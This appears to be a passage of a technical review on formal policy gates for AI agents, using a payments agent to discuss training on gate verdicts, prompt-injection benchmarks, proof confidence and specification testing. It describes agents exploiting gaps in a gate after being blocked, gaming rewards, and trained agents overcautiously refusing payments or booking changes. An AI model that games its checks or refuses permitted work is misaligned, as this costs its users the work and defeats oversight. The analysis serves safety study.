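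So the τ-bench study isn't good evidence that blocked agents look for gaps. Whether capable agents do so is still an open question. It matters because a gate is less useful if agents respond to a refusal by finding a harmful action that the gate permits.

### A policy gate as the training reward

A gate normally discards its verdict after blocking a call. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used these verdicts to train the agent. The boundary the gate enforces then becomes part of what the training favours, as well as a constraint on the agent.

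The gates came from the NOMOS compiler, and the tasks from the banking, travel and workspace parts of AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. The training worked like this:

1. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted the training tasks several times each, with and without attacks, producing 2,351 recorded runs.
2. The gate checked every call in each recording. A run that completed its task without a forbidden call became a good example.
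3. A run with a forbidden call became a bad example, cut off just after that call.
4. The model first learned to imitate good examples, then trained on 113 pairs of a good and a bad run from the same task, learning to favour the good one.

On held-out tasks, training cut the share of runs with a forbidden call from 37.2 to 10.3 per cent and the attack success rate from 12.4 to 0.5 per cent. When the gate was switched back on, it intervened in 8.8 per cent of runs, down from 39.2. The gate's verdicts mattered, since violations fell only to 31.9 per cent when Yu used failed runs without any forbidden call as the bad examples. The model also seems to have learned something more general than one set of rules, because training on banking and travel alone cut violations in the workspace tests from 34.8 to 16.7 per cent.

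Some of the improvement came from the agent making fewer payments. In the banking tests, payments that the gate allowed fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Attackers had asked for some of the earlier payments, so part of this fall was welcome. But the training recordings contained no compliant example of a payment. In the only banking task where the agent had successfully made one, the user wanted it to pay a bill, but the payee's account number was in the bill rather than in the user's message, so the gate counted the payment as forbidden. The agent learned from this needless block to avoid making payments.

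In the travel tests, the agent stopped creating calendar events, and overall success fell from 33.3 to 16.7 per cent. In a related experiment on the airline benchmark, after training on pairs chosen with hand-written rules, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations. It avoided breaking the rules about changes by making none, and still completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks, presumably ones where the right course was to change nothing.

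Gaps carry over as well. Yu writes that such a reward is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". It can be written as:

r = u − λv

Here u is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of calls the gate would refuse, and λ is the penalty for each. For the account holder, v should instead count every breach of the requirement. Take λ = 2 and suppose that the task counts as complete once the agent has cleared the duplicate invoice:

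| What the agent does | Reward from the gate | Reward from the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the duplicate | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 − 2·1 = −1 |
| Asks about it and leaves it unpaid | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards rank these choices in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Yu's banking gate has this gap because it allows payments to anyone already in the account's history. The travel and workspace gates have other gaps, because one travel rule and two workspace rules differ from the policy sentences they represent.

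Yu doesn't report that the trained agent exploited any of these gaps, and the fall in allowed payments suggests it didn't learn to use the one for known payees. But the main measure of violations comes from the same kind of gate as the training, so it can't reveal a gap the two gates share. The benchmark's separate measure of successful attacks covers only the attackers' stated goals, so it would miss a payment misdirected to a known payee. An operator couldn't tell from the drop in interventions alone (from 39.2 to 8.8 per cent) whether the agent had learned the requirement or only the gate's version of it.

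The method was also a mild test of the danger, because the model learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not try new behaviour against the gate and learn from the result. Yu leaves open how to train an agent continually against a live gate. Such training would give the agent many more chances to find gaps, and each gap action that completed a task would earn the full reward.

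## How much a proof of compliance should raise confidence

A gate may greatly reduce the harm an agent does, even if the agent exploits gaps in its boundary. How far a proof should raise confidence in the boundary itself is a separate question with a less encouraging answer. The payment figures and starting probabilities in these calculations are illustrations, not estimates.

### What a perfect gate leaves behind

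Suppose that an agent without a gate makes 10,000 payments. Of these, 3 per cent break the boundary and another 0.2 per cent are gap actions. Suppose too that every payment that breaks the boundary also breaches the requirement, unlike the plumber's bill. The number of bad payments is:

10,000 × (0.03 + 0.002) = 320

A perfect gate blocks 300 of them and leaves the 20 gap actions. But if the agent turns a tenth of its blocked attempts into gap actions, the number left is:

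20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50

| Situation | Bad payments | What the certificate reports |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 320 | No certificate |
| Perfect gate, agent gives up when blocked | 20 | No violations |
| Perfect gate, a tenth of blocked attempts redirected | 50 | No violations |

The certificate is accurate in both cases, so the account holder can't use it to tell 20 bad payments from 50. Nobody knows what the redirected share would be for real agents, and the τ-bench blocking study doesn't settle it.

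The gate also limits the size of each loss. With a cap of 500 euros per payment, 20 gap actions can cost at most 10,000 euros and 50 can cost at most 25,000. Without the gate, a single payment could empty the account.

A gate prevents less harm as agents become more obedient. If only 0.3 per cent of payments broke the boundary, and gap actions stayed at 0.2 per cent, there would be 50 bad payments without a gate and 20 with one. The gate would then prevent 60 per cent of the harm instead of 94 per cent.

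### What a successful proof says about the boundary

Suppose that someone assessing a new boundary is 90 per cent confident that it is valid, so the odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a successful proof:

odds after = odds before × P(proof succeeds | valid) / P(proof succeeds | wrong)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same rule to any check that accepts or rejects an answer, and notes that a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the proof would succeed just as often with a wrong boundary as with a valid one, the odds stay at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent confidence.

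A proof can tell the assessor more if the people who built the system worked from the requirement and never saw the boundary. When the boundary is wrong, their system may do something that the boundary forbids, and the proof will fail. Say that this happens half the time, and that proofs otherwise succeed with some probability q. Then:

P(valid | proof succeeds) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1 × 0.5q) = 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947

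Confidence rises to about 95 per cent, whatever the value of q.

If an agent was built from the boundary, or successfully trained on the gate's verdicts, a proof that it complies is not evidence that the boundary is right. The agent copies the boundary's mistakes, so the proof is no less likely to succeed when the boundary is wrong. The libcrux mismatch was informative only because someone had written the code separately from the specification.

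Separate teams can make the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite experiments in which independently developed programs did not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Two teams might both assume that a known payee must be owed money. If a separately built system exposed a wrong boundary only one time in ten, a successful proof would raise confidence that the boundary is right from 90 to 91 per cent.

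A successful proof can even lower confidence in the boundary. A boundary that leaves something out is easier to satisfy, so a proof may be more likely to succeed when the boundary is wrong. If proofs succeed 60 per cent of the time with a valid boundary and always with a wrong one, a success lowers the odds that the boundary is valid from 9 to 1 to 5.4 to 1, and confidence falls from 90 to 84 per cent. When a proof that should have been difficult succeeds at the first attempt, the statement it proved is worth rereading.

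Expected harm is the chance that the boundary is wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong one would do. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the same step to get from confidence in aircraft software to a probability of failure. If a wrong boundary lets through 20 gap actions in 10,000 payments and a valid one lets through none, the expected number is 2 at 90 per cent confidence and about 1 at 95 per cent. Raising confidence from 90 to 95 per cent with the independent proof removes about one expected bad payment, whereas enforcing the boundary removes 300.

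### Adding a proof to a set of tests

Safety engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked how much a proof adds to confidence in a safety claim already supported by successful tests. The claim they considered is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it is needed. Their model assigns a probability to the specification being correct, and makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification.

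Tests have a similar weakness because they depend on an oracle, the person or system that decides whether each test result was right. Littlewood and Wright assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

In one of their examples, an assessor is 65 per cent confident in the specification and 50 per cent confident in the oracle. The system then passes verification, 4,602 tests without a failure, or both. The first figure below follows from their other assumptions:

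| Evidence | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Proof only | 0.12 |
| Tests only | 0.12 |
| Proof and tests | 0.045 |

The combination is much better than either alone, but multiplying the two doubts gives 0.014, which is less than a third of the correct figure.

Under the same assumptions, the proof lowers the assessor's confidence in the specification from 65 to 49 per cent, because it would always succeed with a wrong specification but only about half the time with a correct one. The system still looks safer overall because a proof against a correct specification rules out most faulty systems.

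Littlewood and Wright also give an extreme case in which a successful proof cuts confidence in the specification from 99.97 to 77.06 per cent. Here they assume that hardly any system is free of faults, so a proof against a correct specification would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. They don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs.

Another of their examples seems more relevant to agents. In it, the assessor is 80 per cent confident in the specification, and the verification is always correct. After a proof and 4,602 successful tests, the remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that case. A tester who thinks that any payment to a known payee is fine will mark the duplicate as correct, however many payments they examine.

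### Software that is "possibly perfect"

Littlewood and Rushby consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The backup was hard-wired and simple enough that such a claim might be plausible.

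They call the simple channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. A valid proof of correctness is therefore not enough, and an assessor must also be confident that the specification captures the critical safety properties.

Let P_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and P_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the assessor's doubts about the two are unrelated, the probability that the whole system fails is at most P_A × P_B. To allow for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, C:

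P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

The suggested values are 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B. The product of P_A and P_B is 1 in 100,000, so the bound is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improve both channels until P_A and P_B are each 1 in 10,000, the product becomes 1,000 times smaller, but the bound falls only by about half because C hasn't changed. Better proofs of either channel would then hardly lower the bound, because almost all of it comes from C, the doubt about the shared requirements.

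The formula underrates the gate if we treat the payments agent as the complex channel and the gate as the simple one. If the critical failure is "a payment the account holder doesn't owe and hasn't agreed to", the gate is imperfect because it lets the duplicate through. P_B is therefore 1, and the formula gives the same result as if there were no gate. The gate does block 300 bad payments, but the formula leaves them out because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does.

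The formula may also give too much confidence, because it assumes that flaws in the backup don't affect whether the main channel fails on a given occasion. This is reasonable for a reactor, whose main software doesn't look for faults in the backup. But an agent that tries one call after another until the gate allows one is more likely to make a bad payment if the gate has a gap.

Some safety engineers doubt that confidence should be a single number. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield later argued that it can't be, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). In their method, Assurance 2.0, people search for "defeaters", reasons why a safety argument might be wrong. The duplicate invoice would be a defeater, and the account holder would have to fix the gap or knowingly accept the risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025)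 points out that the method leaves practitioners to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

### The case for an imperfect boundary

A boundary can be worth enforcing even if it is incomplete. In the harm calculation, the gate prevents 270 of 320 bad payments even when a tenth of blocked attempts are redirected. The account holder would lose this benefit only by trusting the agent with many more payments. If the only bad payments left were the 20 gap actions per 10,000 payments, the agent would have to make 16 times as many payments to bring the number of bad ones back to 320. A company could plausibly reach that volume if it automated its whole accounts department because the agent was "verified".

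A related defence is that a narrow boundary is easier to get right than a full account of good behaviour. Littlewood and Rushby give a good reason to believe this. They argue that critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and that faults often lie in the requirements themselves, so a monitor should check a few simple properties closely tied to safety.

One example is an Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel on a flight to London in February 2005. Tanks feeding two of the engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty. The computer in charge was sending the right commands to the pumps, but a fault kept them from arriving. A separate component measured fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but another computer discarded its warning unless both control computers had failed. A simple monitor could have checked the condition that mattered, which was whether each tank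 held a safe minimum of fuel.

The account holder could do something similar with a rule that the agent may spend at most 2,000 euros a month. If the requirement is to keep losses from the agent's mistakes within that limit, the rule is almost certainly valid, and it covers duplicate payments and errors nobody anticipated. But it doesn't establish that each payment was owed. A narrower boundary deserves more confidence only if people claim less about what it achieves.

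Short rules can also be ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents disagreed about whether an airline customer could upgrade the cabin to make a flight modifiable. The policy supported more than one answer, but the benchmark accepted only one. The paper found gaps in both the airline and the retail policy, though only those in the airline policy lowered scores.

### What people learn by writing a specification

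The best defence of formal methods may rest mainly on the benefits of specifying a system, and little on the final proof. To write a formal specification, people have to settle questions they could leave open in ordinary prose, and they often find mistakes as they do so. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker, 2014) quotes engineers there who list clearer thinking as a benefit of a precise design, separate from the errors that tools can find in it.

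*Formalizing New Navigation Requirements for NASA's Space Shuttle* (Di Vito, 1996) describes how a team translated part of the plans for adding satellite navigation to the Shuttle into formal notation. The plans were about 110 pages of prose, tables and pseudo-code, and the translation was more than 3,300 lines long. The team hadn't yet proved anything, but the translation work exposed problems ranging from minor to substantive, many of which the existing reviews had missed.

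*Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) describes how engineers modelled the logic that selects an aircraft's flight guidance mode. They started with a list of requirements in English and repeatedly corrected it while building a formal model. Most changes were to the list's organisation, but some requirements were "just wrong". A model checker, which searches a model's possible states for violations, later found errors in the model that simulation had missed. All 281 properties eventually passed.

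This evidence is persuasive, although both accounts come from people who promoted formal methods. In the Bayesian calculation, such work justifies a higher starting confidence, perhaps 95 per cent instead of 90. The final proof then raises that confidence by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio. If the 281 properties had passed at the first attempt, the engineers would have learned less about their requirements.

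The benefit also depends on who writes the formulas. When a language model drafts them, as in Soteria, people can approve them without thinking through the questions that writing them would have raised. Formal notation is also better at exposing contradictions and undefined cases than at exposing false beliefs about the world. The payments boundary, for example, is precise, but nothing in "payee(p) ∈ H" prompts anyone to ask whether the money is owed.

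### Do certificates lead people to drop other checks?

All these benefits assume that the account holder's other checks stay in place. Suppose that the account holder reads every statement and recovers the money from four in five bad payments:

| Situation | Bad payments left if someone reads the statements | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 64 | 320 |
| Perfect gate | 4 | 20 |
| Perfect gate, a tenth redirected | 10 | 50 |

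An account holder who gets a certificate and stops reading has fewer bad payments than one who relies on reading alone, but five times as many as one who does both. If the boundary had more gaps, replacing reading with a certificate could easily increase bad payments.

No published study seems to have measured whether people drop other checks after receiving a certificate of an agent's compliance. The closest evidence about ordinary users comes from *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025). Ten people tried a password manager with a green icon next to the features described as formally verified. Three thought the whole product was verified, one of them because the icon appeared in several places.

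Carreira and colleagues then surveyed 200 people, of whom 86.5 per cent agreed that they would be more willing to use a password manager if it were "mathematically correct". One explained that "mathematics doesn't lie". But 76.5 per cent also said they would be more willing if the product had a certificate from the "Password Manager Security Group", a body the researchers had made up. Both studies asked people what they thought, but did not observe whether they became less careful.

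*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether signs of trustworthiness changed how often AI coding assistants verified software before installing it. The assistants verified it in 8 of the 1,344 trials with such a sign and in none of the 384 without one. They checked too rarely for the results to show that the signs made them careless.

The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that some software certification schemes were largely ineffective and others counterproductive. That is a general warning about certificates, but it doesn't show that people dropped other checks because of them.

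There is better evidence that language models trust reassurance too readily, which matters if a company uses one to audit its agents. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from an analysis program. Notes that falsely claimed a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about repaired functions never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them much more often than the false reassurances.

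A certificate of compliance is usually true, unlike a fabricated note. A small preliminary experiment by Liu and Gao is closer to the account holder's problem. One model got 10 of 30 pairs right on its own and 11 when given facts from the analysis program. When the researchers presented those facts as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 right, because it classified more functions as safe after completing the list. An auditor that confirms a known payee and an amount under 500 euros could approve the electrician's second payment in the same way.

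One model's accuracy under false reassurance rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown the notes that failed. Another model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. This remedy wouldn't help with the duplicate invoice, because everything in the certificate would pass.

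## Testing whether the boundary is right

Finding a mistake in the boundary means comparing it with the requirement, which no program can do alone. Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a tool can check code against a specification, but people express their intentions informally, so no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what they intend. People can still test a boundary in several ways, each of which finds different errors.

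### Scenarios judged by people who know the requirement

The simplest test uses particular payments. The account holder decides what the agent should do in each case, before seeing the gate's verdict. A program then runs the same cases through the gate:

| Scenario | Account holder | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Water bill, 120 euros | Pay | Allow |
| Plumber's first bill, 180 euros | Pay | Block |
| Electrician's bill for new work, 450 euros | Pay | Allow |
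| Electrician's duplicate, 450 euros | Don't pay | Allow |

The second row shows a needless block, and the fourth shows a gap action. Scenarios can in principle reveal any kind of boundary error, but only if someone thinks of the right case.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) uses a stricter version for verified software. Each test is a small proof that a specification accepts or rejects one particular result, so it can be done before the program is built. One flawed specification for sorting numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order. A test with the input 1, 6, 7, 2 shows that it accepts an empty list, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

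Such tests found every bug the researchers had planted in five small specifications. They also led to the discovery of three real errors in QBFT, a verified protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. One rule restricted the simulated attacker too much, and two others were too loose. These errors hid each other, so the safety proof passed until the researchers corrected the attacker rule.

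It matters that people judge cases rather than formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a formal rule guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. They were usually right about valid rules but wrong about rules that let the team lose. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

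This result is a warning for anyone who approves rules by reading them, as Soteria's reviewers did clause by clause. The experiment doesn't show that people judge individual payments well, but deciding whether you owe an electrician 450 euros doesn't require training in logic.

### Rules whose condition never arises

Suppose the account holder adds a rule that the agent must check the exchange rate before any payment in dollars. If the agent never pays in dollars, every run satisfies the rule. Logicians say such a rule holds vacuously.

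*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test for rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow". A program checks whether A ever happened in a recorded run. If it didn't, the run provides no evidence that the rule works.

A vacuous rule may cover a rare event, or it may contain a serious mistake. For example, the gate might look for the currency code "USD" when the bank writes "840". The Slack rules that checked a nonexistent "recipient" argument had this kind of mistake, and attacks got past them. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified smart contract whose specification was partly vacuous. Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in that contract in January 2022.

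Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, looked for a related fault in their own checks of whether an agent had finished its work. They found 47 that could pass because the thing to be checked was missing, all in code that had already shipped and passed review. An agent could satisfy such a check by deleting the file it was supposed to produce. One check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of real ones, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

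Vacuity checks also produce unwanted alarms. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users regard some results as meaningless. The checks would find nothing wrong with the original payments boundary, because both of its clauses apply to every payment, including the duplicate.

### Mutating the payments boundary

Mutation testing makes a small deliberate change and asks whether the tests notice. Suppose the account holder has tested only the first three payments below. One mutant replaces "payee in the account's history" with "any payee", and another raises the limit to 5,000 euros:

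| Scenario | Original boundary | Any payee | Limit of 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water company, 120 euros | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Electrician, new work, 450 euros | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Water company, 5,000 euros | Block | Block | Allow |
| *Added later:* stranger, 200 euros | Block | Allow | Block |

The "any payee" mutant gives the same verdicts as the original on the first three scenarios, so someone could accidentally delete the clause about payees without any test failing. Adding the fourth scenario, with the stranger, fixes this. The four scenarios detect both mutants and look like a thorough set of tests.

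But no mutation of these clauses can reveal the missing idea of money owed. Every mutant built from the boundary's own terms computes its verdict from the same three things:

verdict = f(payee, H, amount)

Suppose the electrician sends two invoices in June, one for new work and one a copy of the March bill. The payee, amount and history H are the same for both, so any f returns the same verdict for both. But the requirement allows paying the first and forbids paying the second, so no mutant can match it. Someone can find the error only by starting from the requirement and asking, "What if I have already paid this invoice?"

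In verified software, mutation can also use the program to test the specification. Goldweber and colleagues make a specification stricter and check whether the existing proof still passes. If it does, the program already does more than the specification demands, so the specification may have left something out. Of the 61 surviving mutations they found worth examining, they judged 13 to be false alarms.

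Hints from mutation exposed bugs in two verified systems. Mutation, scenario proofs and an automatic check for loosely constrained outputs together helped uncover ten specification bugs in six systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. One specification, for an Amazon encryption library, would have accepted a program that encrypted every message as a single zero byte.

*MutDafny* (2025) changes the program instead. If a damaged program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to produce evidence that anyone can recheck. It defines a specification as weak if it allows two different outputs for the same input. One specification, for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at a height of 463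 units and steps of at most 1 unit, the original program returned 462, but a program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

Of 3,910 verified methods, 3,323 had weak specifications. People had labelled 218 of the methods by hand, and the evidence contradicted 20 of those labels, nearly always because a specification labelled strong was weak. But this definition of a strong specification doesn't transfer directly to boundaries, since a payments boundary should allow many payments. Silva and colleagues point out that a strong specification can precisely describe the wrong behaviour. And when a gate is built directly from the boundary, there is no separately written program to compare the boundary with.

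### A second boundary written independently

To test the boundary, a second person can write their own version from the same requirement without seeing the first. A program then searches for payments that one version allows and the other blocks, and the account holder decides which version is right. If the second writer allows a payment only when the invoice number is new, the search will find the duplicate. This method is good at finding missing clauses, poor stand-ins and mistranslations, as long as the two writers make different mistakes.

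Separation may not prevent shared errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the worker and the checker separate in their system, but acknowledge that this doesn't show the two make uncorrelated errors. The NOMOS compiler and the rules its researchers wrote by hand omitted the same two retail clauses.

Language models can easily produce a second version, but their mistakes overlap too. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe systems in TLA+, a formal language for software with many interacting parts. Different models failed in similar ways on the same specification. The strongest model wrote valid TLA+ 87 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of its attempts passed a search of every reachable state for violations. Even that figure may be too high. Across one fixed set of models' outputs, the share counted as correct fell from 10.0 to 1.7 per cent when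 the researchers excluded passes in which the described system did nothing or the property being checked ruled nothing out.

Two other studies report rates for different models and tasks. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) also covers TLA+. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses compact models to translate requirements into temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order of events. The aids it gives the models include relevant examples and checks on the form of their output.

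| Study | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | TLA+, strongest model | 16%, or 26% when told the names the checker expected |
| *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* | TLA+, best prompting method | 8.6% |
| *LTLGuard* | Temporal logic, Mistral 7B | 7.1% alone, 40.0% with aids |
| *LTLGuard* | Temporal logic, Qwen2.5 14B | 68.5% alone, 78.6% with aids |
| Silva and colleagues | Verified programs with one method, for which a model had to write a strong specification | 29.8% were strong |

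Several of these models are small, and newer ones would presumably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nearly 99 per cent of the answerable planning puzzles right, so performance depends heavily on the task. A poor draft can still be useful as a second boundary because a person settles each disagreement, but too many bad drafts will waste that person's time.

### Starting from losses

None of these methods gives people a systematic way to think of scenarios. Hazard analysis does. Leveson, who studied the spacecraft losses, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works backwards from what people can't afford to lose:

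1. List the losses and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each action and what information comes back.
3. For each action, ask how it could cause a loss if the controller doesn't take it, takes it when it shouldn't, gets the timing or order wrong, or stops it too soon or too late.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

The account holder could lose money to people who aren't owed it, or lose a service because a bill went unpaid. For the action "pay", the third step might produce this:

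| Type of error | Example | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Not paying when needed | The plumber's bill goes unpaid | Blocks the payment |
| Paying when it causes a loss | The agent pays an invoice that someone has already settled | Allows it |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays for a repair before the electrician has done it | Allows it |
| Stopping too soon or too late | The agent keeps paying a gym after the membership has ended | Allows it |

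Each row becomes a scenario. The first also shows that the requirement was incomplete, because it covered only what the agent must not pay. The fourth step might reveal that the agent can't see bills the account holder pays by hand, which is a domain assumption nobody had written down.

STPA is well suited to finding missing clauses and harmful combinations of harmless steps. Its weakness is that it depends on the initial list of losses. If nobody lists the exposure of private medical bills as a loss, the analysts won't look for it. Most of the support for STPA comes from case studies in fields such as aviation, so it is uncertain how many errors it would find in agents' boundaries.

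### Watching the assumptions

A boundary can pass all these tests and become wrong later. The specification for Jackson's lift works as long as the car travels 8 inches after the motor stops. A technician who recorded that distance at every stop would see it increase with wear well before it reached 12 inches.

The same procedure works for an agent. Someone writes down each domain assumption, chooses a measurement that would show it failing, and decides how to respond if it does. For example, the payments boundary assumes that known payees are people the account holder chose to pay. Yu and colleagues described a trick in which an incoming payment adds a name to the history, and a monitor could raise an alarm when that happens. Before deployment, engineers can also break assumptions deliberately, as Fonseca and colleagues did by simulating disk and network faults.

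The measurement must not come from the agent itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the party being judged supplied the value being tested, and they found three such checks in their own software. Asking the payments agent whether a bill is owed would also be self-attested.

Nothing on the account can measure "owed" directly, so someone has to ask the account holder about a sample of payments. If a share g of payments are gap actions, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is:

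1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

With g at 0.2 per cent, a sample of 20 payments has about a 4 per cent chance of including a gap action. Raising that to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 1,500. It makes more sense to pick suspicious payments, such as repeated amounts to the same payee, and add a few at random to catch errors nobody expected. Monitoring usually detects a mistake only after the agent has made it, and some assumptions fail too quickly for anyone to respond, as happened at Warsaw.

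### An agent that revises its own understanding

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, tested whether an agent can learn where its written policy is wrong. They treat a policy as a function that permits or denies each action in each state. The policy gap is the set of cases where the written policy and the required one disagree:

Gap = {(state, action) : written(state, action) ≠ required(state, action)}

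Testing the boundary includes checking for both harmful actions that the policy allows and harmless actions that it blocks. Choi and colleagues call breaking the written policy an execution failure, and following it where it is wrong an alignment failure.

They built their test from τ-bench, where some expected answers contradict the written policies. Others had treated these contradictions as errors in the answers. Choi and colleagues instead took the answers as the requirement and the policies as flawed. This gave them four gaps:

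- The airline's policy offers compensation for a delay only if the customer also wants to change or cancel the booking.
- It forbids changing the destination, even from one New York airport to another.
- It limits insured cancellations to health or weather reasons.
- The shop's policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different version, so they can't replace a broken chair with the same chair.

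Ten original tasks involved these gaps. For each, the researchers wrote three related tasks: a simpler one, one with a different customer or product, and a harder one.

PolicyBank stores notes about what each tool may do and under which conditions. The agent looks up the relevant notes during a conversation. Afterwards a second model, the Policy Agent, reviews the conversation and feedback from a trusted developer, and may add a note, revise one or change nothing. The feedback is a pass or fail, usually with an explanation, for example that the agent should have offered compensation whether or not the customer wanted to change the booking.

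These are the results on the related airline tasks with Gemini 3 Pro:

| Method | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 0% |
| ReasoningBank, the best rival memory | 23% | 10% |
| PolicyBank, pass or fail only | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, with explanations | 74% | 48% |
| Clarifications written by people | 90% | 87% |

PolicyBank also did better than the other methods with Claude Opus 4.5 and on the retail tasks, and it didn't reduce success on the original airline tasks. The paper reports that it closes up to 82 per cent of the gap to human clarifications, which matches (74 − 1) / (90 − 1). For success on all four attempts, the same calculation gives 55 per cent. This lower figure matters more because a company would want its agent to apply a corrected rule every time.

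The agent's success depended heavily on the explanations, which had to be written by someone who knew the requirement. The related tasks also came straight after the original, so the agent could apply each lesson immediately. All four gaps came from rules that were too strict, which is the kind of mistake the Policy Agent's instructions mostly describe. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to permit more, but not that it can learn to close a gap like the duplicate invoice.

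Even with good feedback, the agent overcorrected in one revision. After learning that the insurance rule was too narrow, it accepted a broader range of reasons and allowed a cancellation that it should have refused. Further feedback led it to distinguish unforeseen events from voluntary changes. The researchers describe the requirement inconsistently. In one version of their clarification, insurance covers "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", but in another it covers any reason the customer gives.

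In ordinary use, feedback would probably be one-sided, since the plumber would complain and the electrician wouldn't. An agent that learns from complaints would gradually loosen its rules. Someone could also complain just to get the rules changed. Choi and colleagues leave noisy and adversarial feedback to future work.

A safer arrangement would let the agent propose changes but leave the gate unchanged until a person approves them. PolicyBank's notes are readable enough for a person to review. Before approving a change, the reviewer should rerun every scenario, especially those where the gate should refuse.

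### Treating the stated rule as evidence

PolicyBank can learn only after a failure. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to become cautious before anything goes wrong. The agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations. Leaving out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

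P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward, in the expected situations, of the behaviour the stated reward produces. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In the experiment, a designer tested a simulated robot on dirt and grass and forgot that it might meet lava. An agent that took the reward literally often drove across the lava. The inverse method allowed for a possible penalty for lava, because a reward with one would have worked equally well in the tests. Its agent planned for the worst plausible reward, so it mostly avoided lava. It did less well when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for a familiar terrain.

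The same reasoning applies to the payments boundary, although it isn't a reward. Suppose every bill the account holder had in mind from a known payee was owed. For those bills, "pay known payees" and "pay what is owed" give the same results, so the written rule is equally good evidence for both. The duplicate bill is the first case where they differ, and a cautious agent would ask before paying it.

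This works only if "owed" is among the possibilities the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to perform well unless its starting assumptions include something close to the true reward. A cautious agent also avoids unfamiliar things that would turn out to be good, such as a pot of gold on new ground. The payments agent might interrupt the account holder about every new kind of bill.

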